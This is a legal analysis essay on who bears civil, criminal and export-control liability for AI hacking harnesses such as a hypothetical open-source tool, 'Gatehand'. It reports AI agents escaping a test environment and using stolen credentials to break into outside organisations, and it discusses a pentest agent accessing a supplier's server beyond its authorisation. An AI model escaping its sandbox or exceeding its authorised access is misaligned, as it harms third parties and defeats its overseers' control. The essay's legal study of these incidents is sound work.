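### Who pays for damage from defective software

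The Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) makes a manufacturer liable to compensate people for damage caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not at fault. It expressly counts software as a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its author develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. If a company builds that software into a product it sells, an injured person can claim from the company but not from the author. The CRA divides responsibility in the same way, making the company responsible for the security of everything in its product.

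Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses the property only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally. If a defect made a paid agent wipe a student's family photographs, the student could claim for the cost of recovering them, but a bank could not claim for wiped business records.

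The directive is less clear about source code, the human-readable text that programmers write. Its introduction excludes "the mere source code of software" from the definition of a product because it is information. In a footnote to the draft CRA guidance, the European Commission inferred that manufacturers who place such code on the market cannot be liable under the directive, although they may be liable under national law.

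Many harnesses are written in languages such as Python, in which the user runs the source code directly. If the footnote covered them, a company could avoid liability for a paid harness by delivering it as source code, while a competitor selling the same program in compiled form would be liable. A more sensible reading is that the exclusion covers code as something to read or adapt, and that a company selling a working program is selling a product, whatever its form.

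### The three laws applied to Gatehand

The table compares three ways of publishing Gatehand in the EU. It assumes that nobody offers it for a high-risk use, and that the foundation is a non-profit that supports Gatehand for business use.

| Law | Volunteer with a free edition | Foundation with a free edition | Company with a paid edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Practically no duties | Practically no duties, unless the transparency rules apply | No high-risk duties, but the transparency rules may apply |
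| Cyber Resilience Act | No duties | Steward: security policy, cooperation with authorities and some reporting, without fines | Manufacturer: secure defaults, updates, documentation and reporting, with fines |
| Product Liability Directive | Not liable | Not liable if it supplies Gatehand outside a commercial activity | Liable for injury and for damage to private property and data that a defect causes |

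The company's size makes little difference to its duties under the CRA, though a small company cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. It also matters little whether the company wrote the code. If it takes the volunteer's free code, adds a model and a support contract, and sells the package under its own name, it has all the duties in the last column.

### Whom these laws protect

Two incidents involving the paid edition show whom these laws mainly protect. In the first, the control panel has no login, just as Cairn's had none. An intruder opens the panel used by a bank's testing team and reads about the bank's weaknesses. The missing login is a vulnerability in the product that an attacker has exploited, so once the company learns of this, it must warn the authorities within 24 hours, inform the affected users and fix the fault.

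In the second incident, the panel has a secure login, and a thief uses the paid edition to copy the bank's customer records. The thief exploits weaknesses in the bank's systems, but the CRA defines a vulnerability as a weakness in the product concerned, and Gatehand worked as designed. The duty to report severe incidents does not apply either. It covers threats to the product's own ability to protect data and functions, and malicious code in the product or in its user's systems, but the user here is the thief, not the bank. The company would therefore have to report the open panel but not the theft, even if the theft did far more harm.

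The Product Liability Directive, by contrast, also covers people who did not use the product. A passer-by injured by an exploding battery can claim, and so could someone whose private files were deleted by a stranger's faulty agent. But the claimant must show that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A victim could argue that an attack tool without safeguards is defective because its misuse is so easy to foresee. That argument is difficult to make because authorised testers buy the tool precisely for its ability to break in. Even if it succeeded, the bank could not claim because it is not an individual, and its customers would struggle to claim because the thief copied their data without destroying or corrupting it.

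Some provisions of the CRA protect people who don't use the product. Products must minimise their negative effects on the availability of services provided by other devices or networks. For a paid version of Gatehand, this could mean limiting the rate of login attempts so that a test does not overload the target's server. That would reduce the disruption to a victim, but a slower attack can still succeed.

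A potentially stronger provision allows authorities to act against a product that meets every CRA requirement but still presents a significant cybersecurity risk. According to the CRA's introduction, such a product might endanger people's health, essential services or other public interests, and authorities could require the company to remove the risk, or to withdraw or recall the product. The CRA defines cybersecurity risk as the potential for loss or disruption from an incident, and the loss need not fall on the product's user. An authority could therefore argue that a paid harness presents a significant cybersecurity risk if criminals repeatedly use it against hospitals.

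That argument is plausible, but the power is designed for products on the market. It would not cover a volunteer's free edition, which a thief is more likely to choose, and recalling a paid edition would not remove the free copies. Outside such exceptional cases, these laws deal with faults that make a harness unsafe to run, so they do not protect a bank attacked with a well-made one. The bank might be able to sue under national negligence law, but it would have to show that the harness's author owed it a duty of care.

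### Are the exemptions justified?

The main argument for the exemptions is that a volunteer could not do a manufacturer's work. A volunteer who had to keep technical documentation for ten years and fix vulnerabilities for five would probably stop publishing or publish anonymously. Lawful users would lose a maintained tool, while thieves could keep using old copies. The CRA also places the cost on people who earn money from the code. When a company sells a product built on a free harness, its customers pay for security checks, and the company's duty to share fixes with the maintainer can make the free version safer.

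This arrangement suits Gatehand less well than a code library. Most people use a library only as part of a finished product that someone else has checked, but they can download and run Gatehand as it is. A testing firm that uses the free edition on a client's network is not placing a product on the market, so it is not a manufacturer, and neither is the volunteer. Nobody has a duty under the CRA to add the missing login, although the client's secrets are as exposed as they would be with a paid edition.

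Price is also a poor measure of danger. Cairn was free, and its attackers reached more than 100 companies. If an individual publishes free and paid editions with the same insecure panel, the CRA requires them to fix only the paid one, even if the free one has a hundred times as many users. Buyers can reasonably expect more from something they have paid for, which is an argument for the exemptions, but the testing firm's client did not choose the free edition and may not know that the firm uses it.

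The exemptions are therefore easier to justify for demanding duties than for light ones. Five years of support is a lot to ask of a volunteer, but enabling a login by default and providing an address for reporting vulnerabilities take much less work and protect people who had no say in the choice of tool. Even these duties would be hard to enforce against an anonymous author in another country, and making them law might discourage some people from publishing small experiments.

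Ending the exemptions would do little for the thief's victims, because even a company that sells Gatehand has few duties towards them under these three laws. Protecting the bank from a harness that works as intended would require rules about the attack or supplying the means for it. In Europe, those rules are mainly in criminal law.

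## When writing, sharing or running a hacking tool is a crime

Criminal law can apply to people whom product law doesn't cover, including a volunteer who gives a program away. But lawmakers can't ban all programs that break into computers, because security teams need them. Under European criminal laws, liability therefore depends on the state of mind of whoever made or shared the tool, and usually on the tool itself as well. These laws treat writing a tool for thieves as a crime, but they differ on whether an author who publishes a tool for testers commits a crime by continuing to work on it after learning that thieves are using it.

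### Tools "designed or adapted primarily" for crime

Many of these laws follow the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime*, usually called the Budapest Convention. The Council of Europe is separate from the EU, and Canada, Japan and the United States also signed the convention in 2001. Article 6 requires countries to make it a crime to produce, sell, import, distribute or otherwise make available a program "designed or adapted primarily" for breaking into a computer, intercepting data, damaging data or seriously disrupting a system. The person must act intentionally and without right, and must intend the program to be used for one of those offences. The article can cover free programs because it doesn't require payment.

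The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime (ETS No. 185) Explanatory Report* (2001) describes two simpler rules that the drafters considered and rejected. Prosecutors would rarely be able to prove a case if the article covered only programs made exclusively for crime, and guilt would depend on the defendant's intent alone if it covered every program. The drafters compromised by covering programs made "primarily" for crime, which they expected would "usually exclude dual-use devices" (those with both lawful and criminal uses).

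Gatehand may be a dual-use program even though everything it does helps its user get into a computer. The offence is access without right, so a break-in that the owner has permitted is not an offence, and a tool designed for break-ins is not necessarily designed for crime. Article 6(2) supports this reading, because it rules out liability when someone makes or shares a tool for purposes such as authorised testing or protecting a computer system.

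The European Union's *Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) adopts the same formula. Article 7, *Tools used for committing offences*, requires member states to punish people who make or distribute such programs "with the intention" that someone use them for an offence, at least in cases that are not minor. The directive's introduction says this means direct intent, to avoid punishing people who produce tools for legitimate purposes such as security testing. An author who merely expects some misuse does not have direct intent. Member states can, however, punish more than the directive requires.

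### Germany's two-stage test

Section 202c of the German criminal code punishes anyone who prepares a computer break-in or an interception of data by making, obtaining, selling or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit such an offence. The maximum sentence is now two years in prison, according to lexmea's *§ 202c StGB*, up from one year when the section took effect in 2007. The section does not expressly require crime to be the program's primary purpose, and while the bill was before parliament, the government explained that a program could be covered if crime was only one of its objective purposes.

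Three people who used security tools complained to the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG). One managed a company that carried out penetration tests, partly with malicious programs from anonymous hacker forums. Another used Linux and had installed nmap, a program for gathering information about other computers. The third, a computing professor in Berlin, was in much the same position as Gatehand's author. The professor put security tools on a website for students, where anyone could download them. Some students had reportedly used the tools to break into other people's computers, and the professor had reminded them of the law and told them to stop.

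In *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the BVerfG refused to admit the complaints because section 202c did not apply to what the three complainants were doing. The court reasoned that a purpose, in ordinary German, is something a person intends, and that other sections of the code refer to a tool's suitability for crime when lawmakers mean suitability. A program is therefore covered only if someone developed or modified it intending to use it for these offences. That intention must also show outwardly, either in the program's design or in marketing and distribution clearly aimed at illegal use. A program is not covered merely because it is especially suitable for crime.

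The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, had told the court that programs have no clear purpose, because their purpose depends on the situation in which people use them. The court avoided much of this problem by judging a program's purpose by its developer's intentions. This helps Gatehand's author, whose intentions were lawful. It also means that a fork needs its own assessment, since a thief who modifies Gatehand for a robbery may give the modified version a criminal purpose.

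If a program has a criminal purpose, liability under German law also depends on the intent of the person who made or shared it. The court relied on the prevailing view that conditional intent is enough. A person has conditional intent if they expect that someone will use the program for crime and accept that result, even if they would prefer otherwise. The court added that this intent can naturally be inferred when someone posts a criminal program freely on the internet, because they can no longer tell who will get it.

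On its own, this second stage could make many open-source authors criminals, because they know that they cannot choose their users. They are safe mainly because dual-use programs are excluded before this stage. The court did not have to decide whether the professor had accepted the students' misuse, because nothing suggested that the tools had a criminal purpose. The company manager's malicious programs probably had a criminal purpose, but the manager used them with clients' permission and so was not preparing an offence. The judges advised keeping thorough records of that permission.

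### Britain's test of likely misuse

Section 3A of the British *Computer Misuse Act 1990* applies to "any article", whatever its design or purpose. It is an offence to make, adapt or supply an article intending that someone use it for a computer offence, or to supply one "believing that it is likely to be used" for such an offence. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales. According to the CPS's *Computer Misuse Act*, its guidance on the law, the supplier must actually believe that criminal use is likely, and a mere suspicion is not enough. The Act does not define "likely", so prosecutors should look at what the article does and how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it. For example, they should consider whether the supplier sent it to a closed, vetted list of security professionals or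 posted it openly. They should also ask:

- Did its developer make it primarily, deliberately and solely to commit a computer misuse offence?
- Is it available on a wide commercial scale, through legitimate channels?
- Do people widely use it for legitimate purposes?
- Does it have a substantial installed base?
- In what context did the offender use it, compared with its original intended purpose?

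These questions favour established commercial products. When Gatehand is first released, it has no installed base or record of legitimate use, nobody sells it, and its author has posted it openly. The question about its development favours the author, and the last question may too, since the author's stated purpose was authorised testing. A disclaimer on the front page can therefore count for more here than in product law, but it would not help an author who privately believed that criminals were the likely users.

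It is also unclear whether the "article" that must be likely to be used for crime is the program as a whole or each copy. Suppose 10,000 people download Gatehand and 50 of them are thieves. Someone will almost certainly commit a crime with Gatehand, but the chance that any one copy goes to a thief is only 0.5%. An author who foresees those numbers believes that criminal use of the program is likely, but not criminal use of any given copy. The copy-by-copy reading seems fairer, because otherwise nearly any popular security tool would expose its author to prosecution. The CPS's questions about legitimate use also suggest weighing lawful uses against criminal ones, but its guidance does not settle which reading is correct.

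### Taylor Huddleston and NanoCore

The United States, for example, had a strong case against Taylor Huddleston, who created NanoCore, a remote access tool that lets its user control someone else's computer. Users could steal passwords, emails and instant messages, and secretly turn on the victim's webcam. Huddleston sold NanoCore for $25 and promoted it on a popular hacking forum between 2012 and 2016, according to IBTimes UK's *What is NanoCore?* (2018).

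Huddleston also sold Net Seal, a licensing program that helped other people distribute malicious software for a fee. One of them, Zachary Shames, used it to supply such software to 3,000 people, who infected 16,000 computers. Official accounts differ on how many computers NanoCore's own users infected or tried to infect. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Arkansas Man Sentenced to Prison for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2018) puts the number in the tens of thousands, while the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia's *Man Sentenced for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2018) puts it at more than 100,000.

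Prosecutors charged Huddleston with aiding and abetting computer intrusions, but did not accuse Huddleston of breaking into anyone's computer. The Hacker News (2018) described the charge as a rare step against someone who had only made and sold the tools. Huddleston pleaded guilty in July 2017 and admitted intending the products for malicious use. In February 2018, a judge sentenced Huddleston to 33 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release.

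Huddleston's admission settled the question of intent, so no jury had to decide whether the forum advertising or the secret webcam feature proved it. That limits what other tool authors can learn from the case. Still, his conduct was consistent with the admission. He advertised to hackers, included a feature for spying on people without their knowledge, and provided an ongoing service to customers who distributed malicious software.

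An author who sells nothing and knows no user is in a much better position. Giving a tool away is not a defence in itself, because aiding and abetting does not require payment, but selling it creates more evidence. Gatehand's author has no customer list, earns nothing from thieves and has provided no service like the one to Shames. A prosecutor would have to rely on the code, the places where the author promoted it, and the author's public messages. Published code may also have some protection as speech in the United States.

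If the author announced Gatehand on a forum where people trade stolen passwords, a jury might infer that thieves were its intended users. Helping a particular user would be riskier still. Suppose someone writes that Gatehand keeps failing to get into a certain shop's payment system, makes clear that the shop has not agreed to a test, and asks for a fix. An author who supplies the fix is helping with a specific crime, even if neither knows the other's name.

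### Gatehand's author at three moments

We can compare the European tests by following Gatehand's author over time. The author publishes Gatehand for authorised testing and hopes only testers will use it. Three months later, a bank reports that a thief has used it to steal customer records. The author leaves the download page up and, a month later, releases a version with more features.

| Rule | At publication | After the first report of misuse | After adding features with misuse known |
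|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention and Directive 2013/40 | No offence | No offence, because knowing about misuse is not intending it | An offence only if the new version is primarily for crime and the author intends that use |
| Section 202c, Germany | No offence, because Gatehand is dual-use | No offence, because its purpose has not changed | No offence for an ordinary feature, but possibly one if the change shows a criminal purpose |
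| Section 3A, Britain: intending criminal use | No offence | No offence | An offence only if the author now intends criminal use |
| Section 3A, Britain: believing criminal use likely | Probably no offence | Uncertain if the author keeps supplying it | The greatest risk, whatever the feature does |

The bank's report cannot make the original publication a crime, because liability depends on the author's state of mind at that time. But it can affect liability for later supply. Under the British rule, each download from a page the author controls is arguably a new supply, and the author now knows about one theft. A single theft among thousands of lawful uses would hardly prove that the author believed criminal use was likely. A campaign like the one in which a hacker used Cairn to break into more than 100 companies would be stronger evidence. Withdrawing the program, as ARTEX's author did,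 would end the author's own supply, but existing copies could still circulate.

The laws differ most at the third moment. Suppose the author adds a login to Gatehand's control panel so that strangers can't read testers' findings. The login does not give Gatehand a criminal purpose under the convention, the directive or German law. But the author has supplied a new version while knowing about the theft, so the British rule could in principle apply, even though the change protects the public. Prosecutors must also consider the public interest, which would give them good reason not to bring such a case, but the author would be relying on their judgement.

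If the author adds a module that erases the target's records of the break-in, the module alone doesn't prove a criminal purpose, because some authorised testers would want it to find out whether a bank's staff notice an intruder who covers their tracks. But if the author advertised it as a way to avoid arrest, German law could treat the modified program as criminal, and conditional intent would then be enough. Under the directive's minimum rule, a prosecutor would still have to prove that the author directly intended someone to use it for an offence.

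The British rule is therefore the only one of these that could make it a crime simply to keep sharing a tool. That is defensible, because an author who believes the next copy will probably help a thief has a reason to stop. But authors come to believe this only after learning about the misuse, so the rule could also discourage them from investigating who uses their tools.

### The user who orders a break-in

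Criminal law is usually easier to apply to the thief who runs Gatehand. The thief knows that the bank has not given permission and tells the agent to get in. The model's choice of password or order of steps makes no difference, because the thief intended the result and set the agent to work.

A user who lets the agent choose the target can still commit an offence, at least in Britain. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act, it is an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The CPS explains that the intent need not concern any particular program or data, and that the computer performing the function can be the offender's own. The Hermes Agent user in Zhuhai, who sent one instruction and left the agent to find targets, would fit this description even though the agent failed to get in. Section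 202a of the German code, by contrast, covers only someone who gains access by overcoming a protection.

A thief in Britain can commit an offence even earlier, by downloading Gatehand intending to use it to break in. In 2015, Parliament extended section 3A to people who obtain a tool for their own criminal use, and the official notes on *Section 42* of the Serious Crime Act link the change to Article 7 of the EU directive. In Germany, downloading Gatehand is not an offence under section 202c, whatever the thief plans to do with it, because Gatehand's own purpose is lawful.

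### When the agent goes beyond its instructions

The case is harder when the user never wanted an unlawful break-in. Suppose the bank's security team runs Gatehand against the 12 machines named in its contract. On one of them, the agent finds a password for a server belonging to the bank's payment supplier. It logs in and copies a list of files. The bank's permission does not cover the supplier's server, so the access is unauthorised, but nobody on the team asked for it or knew about it.

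Section 1 of the British Act probably does not apply, because the team did not know that the agent would access a computer without permission. The CPS states that recklessness is not enough for this offence. Section 3 covers acts that impair a computer. Recklessness about the damage is enough for that offence, but the offender must still know that the act is unauthorised, so the team would have the same defence if Gatehand had crashed the supplier's server.

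German law could be stricter, since it generally treats conditional intent as intent. If Gatehand had gone beyond the permitted machines in two earlier tests and the team ran it again with the same settings, a prosecutor could argue that the team expected another unlawful login and accepted it. The team could answer that it trusted the agent to follow its instructions this time. Even if that trust was foolish, it would amount to negligence rather than intent.

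The position changes once the team knows what the agent is doing. If a tester watches the agent enter the supplier's server and lets it continue, the later access is no longer an accident. The same is true if the tester recognises the supplier's address in Gatehand's approval prompt and approves the login. An approval step can therefore prevent an offence, but it can also create evidence against a user who approves the wrong action. A user who turns approvals off may find it easier to claim ignorance, but courts can limit this advantage by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, as American courts sometimes do.

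### The American debate of autumn 2026

AI companies' own tests brought this problem to public attention in the United States. OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face for information they needed to complete a task. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). In some of Anthropic's tests, the prompt described the model's environment as simulated, but a configuration error had left the model connected to real systems.

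The main federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that a defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) notes that nobody at the companies directed or asked the agents to attack. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge for these incidents under current law.

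To show how strange this result is, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the Hugging Face attack would read like an indictment with a confession if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent". The comparison shows how serious the conduct was, but an employee who breaks into a server has intentions that prosecutors can prove and may be able to attribute to the company. Courts have no established way to find intent in an AI agent or attribute it to the company.

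By the time of that hearing, a federal appeals court had already made it harder to treat the agent as the intruder. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose AI browser shops on Amazon's site for its users, and had obtained a preliminary injunction under the CFAA, which the Ninth Circuit overturned in August. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), the court reasoned that a person, not the tool, does the "accessing". That still leaves the question of which person. With Gatehand, the obvious candidate is the user, who runs the program on their own computer and chooses the target. The author takes no part in the run and may not know about it.

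Some people have asked why the AI companies should be treated differently from Robert Morris, who was convicted under the CFAA after a self-spreading program he released in 1988 disrupted much of the early internet. Morris did not mean to cause so much disruption, but he did intend the program to enter other people's computers, whereas the AI companies' staff did not intend their agents to do so. His case is therefore more like that of a thief whose agent does more damage than planned than that of a tester whose agent enters computers the tester did not intend it to enter.

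Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, thinks the companies' defence gets weaker with each incident. Kajunju told Johnson that the first company could say it did not know its agents would behave this way, but that after several attacks no company can. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti made a similar point to Tucker, comparing the companies to someone who owns a tiger and leaves its cage unlocked. These are good arguments for calling the companies careless but weaker arguments about intent, because knowing that agents sometimes break into computers is different from knowing that a particular agent is about to enter a particular computer without permission. That difference gets smaller the more often a particular set-up has caused a break-in.

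Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, suggests that Congress may need to act, because hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in. On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill that would make both the developers of AI agents and the people who run them criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Its prospects are uncertain because Hawley's call for new AI rules conflicts with the position of the White House and much of his party (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

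The bill's terms for developers would matter most to harness authors. According to 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (in Chinese), a developer would be liable for failing to put in place reasonable safeguards against hacking if the developer knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. This is much broader than the rule in the Budapest Convention, because a developer could commit a crime through carelessness, without wanting or expecting anyone to break in.

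Gatehand is made for hacking, so its author plainly knows that it can hack. If the author counted as the agent's developer, the case would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. A court might accept Gatehand's approval step as a sensible default, or might decide that it doesn't count as a safeguard because a thief can remove it in seconds. On the stricter view, it is hard to see how anyone could lawfully publish an open-source harness for penetration testing, because users can remove any safeguard its author adds. The author might instead argue that the developer is whoever connects Gatehand to a model, because there is no agent until someone does.

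## Export controls on intrusion software and what they teach

Once an author has made or shared a tool, criminal courts look at the author's state of mind. Export controls can apply earlier, because a seller needs the government's permission before sending certain products abroad. Since 2013, governments have tried to apply these controls to software for breaking into computers. They had to decide which tools to cover, how to avoid obstructing security research and what to do about free code. Anyone regulating Gatehand would face much the same decisions.

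### What governments agreed in December 2013

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that keep a common list of weapons and dual-use products and control their export. It began in the mid-1990s, after the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc ended. Members agree on changes to the list by consensus each December, but the arrangement is not legally binding. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) explains that each state decides how to apply the list and that no member can veto another's exports. China, where the Hermes Agent attacker was based, is not a member.

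In the early 2010s, researchers found that governments with poor human rights records were using European spyware. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) describes the best-known cases. Gamma International's FinFisher could read a phone's messages, track its location and record its calls. Researchers found evidence that governments in Egypt, Bahrain, Turkmenistan and Myanmar had it, although Gamma denied at the time that the products were FinFisher. Ethiopia's government used FinFisher and similar spyware from the Italian company Hacking Team against opposition members and journalists abroad. The Wassenaar list had no category for such products. After a campaign by privacy and human rights groups, Wassenaar members added controls in December 2013 on systems that monitor whole networks and on products connected with "intrusion software".

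Under the definition, intrusion software is software that someone specially designed or modified to avoid detection by "monitoring tools", such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's "protective countermeasures", such as a sandbox that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. It must also do at least one of the following:

- take data from the device, or change data on it
- change the "standard execution path" of a program so that it carries out instructions from outside.

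The members controlled software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. They also controlled the technology for developing intrusion software, which mostly means technical information. If the police plant FinFisher on an activist's phone, the hidden program on the phone is intrusion software, and the controlled product is the system the police use to plant it and collect the messages.

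This two-step design let governments license the sale of complete spyware systems without licensing every piece of malicious code. Researchers constantly exchange samples of such code to defend against it, as well as exploits, which take advantage of a particular flaw. If intrusion software itself had been on the list, even a traveller carrying an infected phone across a border might have been exporting a controlled product.

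### Why researchers thought the definition was too broad

Many security researchers were not satisfied. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, argue that the definition wrongly equates a technique with one of its uses, because many harmless programs change how other programs run. Microsoft's Detours library does this to help programmers monitor and debug software, and BlackICE, an early firewall for Windows, did it to install itself.

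These examples are weaker than they look, because the definition also requires that the software be designed to avoid detection or defeat protections. Bratus and colleagues make a stronger argument about automation. They point out that researchers make progress by automating their work, including the search for flaws and the writing of exploits that show which flaws are most urgent. The two-step design doesn't control a single exploit, but it can control the program that produces exploits. This criticism matters more now than it did in 2014, because a harness like Gatehand can automate attacks.

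Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, meaning software designed to send data out of a device or network without the informed permission of a user or administrator. The proposal fits FinFisher well, because spyware is of little use unless it can do this secretly. It fits Gatehand badly, because the bank's security team has permission to send data out using the same code that the thief runs without permission.

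Thomas Dullien, a security researcher in Switzerland, was more worried about the power that vague rules give to officials. In *Adding exploits to Wassenaar was a mistake if you care about security*, he explains that researchers can prove a flaw is dangerous only by building a working exploit, and that they often need to share it with colleagues in other countries. He imagines a researcher who reports browser flaws to an American company. The researcher's own intelligence service tells him that he has been breaking export law, but that he can easily get permission in future if he lets the service use each exploit for three months first. In this way, a government could use rules meant to protect dissidents from surveillance to expand its own surveillance.

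Bob's exploits were not on the control list, but his explanation of how he developed them could have been controlled technology. A researcher without a lawyer would have struggled to tell the two apart, so Dullien's fear was reasonable even though the post overstates what the members had agreed to control.

### The American proposal and the 2017 revision

The dispute became urgent in May 2015, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, proposed rules to implement the agreement. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), the proposal published in the Federal Register, would have required exporters to get a licence for every country except Canada.

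BIS expressly included penetration-testing products that use intrusion software, so an American company would have needed a licence to sell one to a bank in Frankfurt. BIS promised to look favourably on some applications, such as those for the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. But it planned, as a rule, to refuse licences for products that had or supported zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker, or rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence in a system. A bank testing whether it could withstand a skilled attacker might need a tool with those abilities.

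BIS received almost 300 comments. Many commenters argued that the controls covered far more than governments intended, that they would make companies apply for licences for ordinary security work, and that the control on technology could cripple research. Part of the problem was in the Wassenaar text itself, so the United States went back to the other members in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate it.

The members published the result in December 2017. As the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) explains, they used the term "command and control" to narrow the control on software and equipment and target tools that can be used maliciously. They excluded products that only provide basic software updates. They also exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure covers reporting a flaw to the people responsible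 for fixing it, or analysing it with them. Cyber incident response covers exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it.

Under the revised text, Bob could explain his exploit to the browser's maker without a licence, but the exemption did not cover discussing it with a friend abroad who had no responsibility for fixing the browser. The revision therefore protected the most useful exchanges but not all the informal collaboration Dullien had described.

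### The American licence exception

BIS issued its new rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. The rule controls the products on the revised Wassenaar list, but an exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports lets exporters send them to most destinations without applying for a licence.

The exception depends mainly on who receives the product. Under the final version in the Federal Register (2022), it does not cover embargoed countries, and it generally does not cover government customers in a longer list of countries that raise security concerns. In some of those countries, including China, it also excludes private customers, but exporters can still supply intrusion-related products without a licence to banks, insurers, medical institutions and subsidiaries of American companies, or to other private recipients for vulnerability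 disclosure or incident response.

An exporter also loses the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the product to interfere with information or computer systems without the owner's authorisation. Authorisation is the one real difference between Gatehand's lawful and unlawful users. A company selling a paid edition could check for it by asking each customer for evidence of permission to test their targets.

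One company objected that it would have to check whether researchers abroad had government connections before working with them, and that this would discourage collaboration. BIS kept the requirement because a government could otherwise get the tools through someone acting on its behalf. Both concerns are reasonable, and a rule based on who receives the tools probably can't avoid discouraging some collaboration.

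### Europe's control on expected use

The European Union includes the Wassenaar controls in Annex I to Regulation 2021/821, the Dual-Use Regulation. Article 5 adds a "catch-all" control for surveillance products not listed there. It can require an export licence if a product may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war.

SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes two ways Article 5 can take effect. A national authority can tell an exporter that it needs a licence. Or an exporter that becomes aware of a prohibited use through its own checks must inform the authority, which then decides whether the export needs a licence. Under the European Commission's guidelines of October 2024, "aware" means having positive knowledge of the intended misuse. An exporter must assess sales case by case.

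Article 5 covers only products specially designed for the covert surveillance of people. According to the guidelines, covert surveillance must have been the main purpose of the product's design, though the product can have other uses. SIPRI suggests the control might cover some "dual-intent" tools, such as vulnerability scanners, which organisations use to test their own defences and attackers use to find targets. That is hard to reconcile with the main-purpose test, because a scanner looks for weaknesses in computers and does not ordinarily monitor people.

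Gatehand would probably fall outside Article 5 for the same reason. The thief's purpose would not meet the test either, since stealing a bank's customer records is a serious crime but not usually internal repression or a violation of the laws of war. Article 5 would be more likely to apply if a company adapted Gatehand to monitor activists' messages secretly and sold it to a security service. Such a use is realistic, since Unit 42 found human rights groups among Cairn's targets, but the attackers used free software, so no exporter had checked who they were.

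### What the controls have achieved

The available figures do not suggest that licensing has stopped much of the surveillance trade. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) counts 320 applications to export surveillance products in 2024, of which 233 were for systems that intercept telecommunications. Governments issued 293 licences and 13 refusals that year, refusing about 4% of the cases they decided. In 2023 they issued 330 licences and 20 refusals, a refusal rate of about 6%.

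A low refusal rate doesn't prove that the controls are failing, because companies may avoid applying for sales that they expect a government to block. The destinations are more troubling. Human Rights Watch asked all 27 member states for information and found exports of surveillance technology from Bulgaria to Azerbaijan and from Poland to Rwanda. Both exporting governments had the power to refuse but chose not to use it. The organisation's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026) reports that between 2018 and 2023 Bulgaria approved exports to countries likely to use the equipment for repression.

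The newer catch-all control had also had little effect by late 2024. SIPRI described its use then as limited, probably in part because exporters did not understand how to apply it. The public figures are too general to show how many harmful sales any of the controls have prevented. Human Rights Watch blames the Commission's reporting guidelines, which it says are too weak for anyone to assess whether the system meets its human rights aims.

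Licensing has at least given prosecutors a law to enforce. In 2023, prosecutors in Munich charged four former FinFisher managers with supplying spyware to Turkey without the required export licence. Without the licensing rule, prosecutors would probably have had to connect the managers to what the buyer did with the spyware, which would have been much harder to prove.

The evidence of harm to research is mostly anecdotal. In 2015, HP withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of legal complications in moving exploits across borders. Bratus and colleagues predicted harm from the 2013 text, and Dullien's Bob is a hypothetical example. Their warnings helped change the rules, so finding little harm to research after 2017 would not show that they were wrong about the original text.

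BIS expected its final rule to produce only 170 extra licence applications a year, at a total cost of $2,520, based on about half an hour of form-filling for each. One commenter called the figure a gross underestimate, though nobody offered another. The figure leaves out the time a small company spends finding out whether it needs a licence, which may cost far more than filling in the form. However, the 2021 version drew only 12 comments, compared with almost 300 in 2015, a rough sign that the revisions had answered many of the objections.

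### Why published code is exempt

American export rules do not apply to software that is already available to the public. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) confirm that this includes software related to intrusion. The *EU list of dual use items* (2025) similarly exempts technology in the public domain, and its general note on software does the same for programs. Here, "public domain" means that people may pass the material on freely, even if its author still holds the copyright. An open-source licence satisfies that condition.

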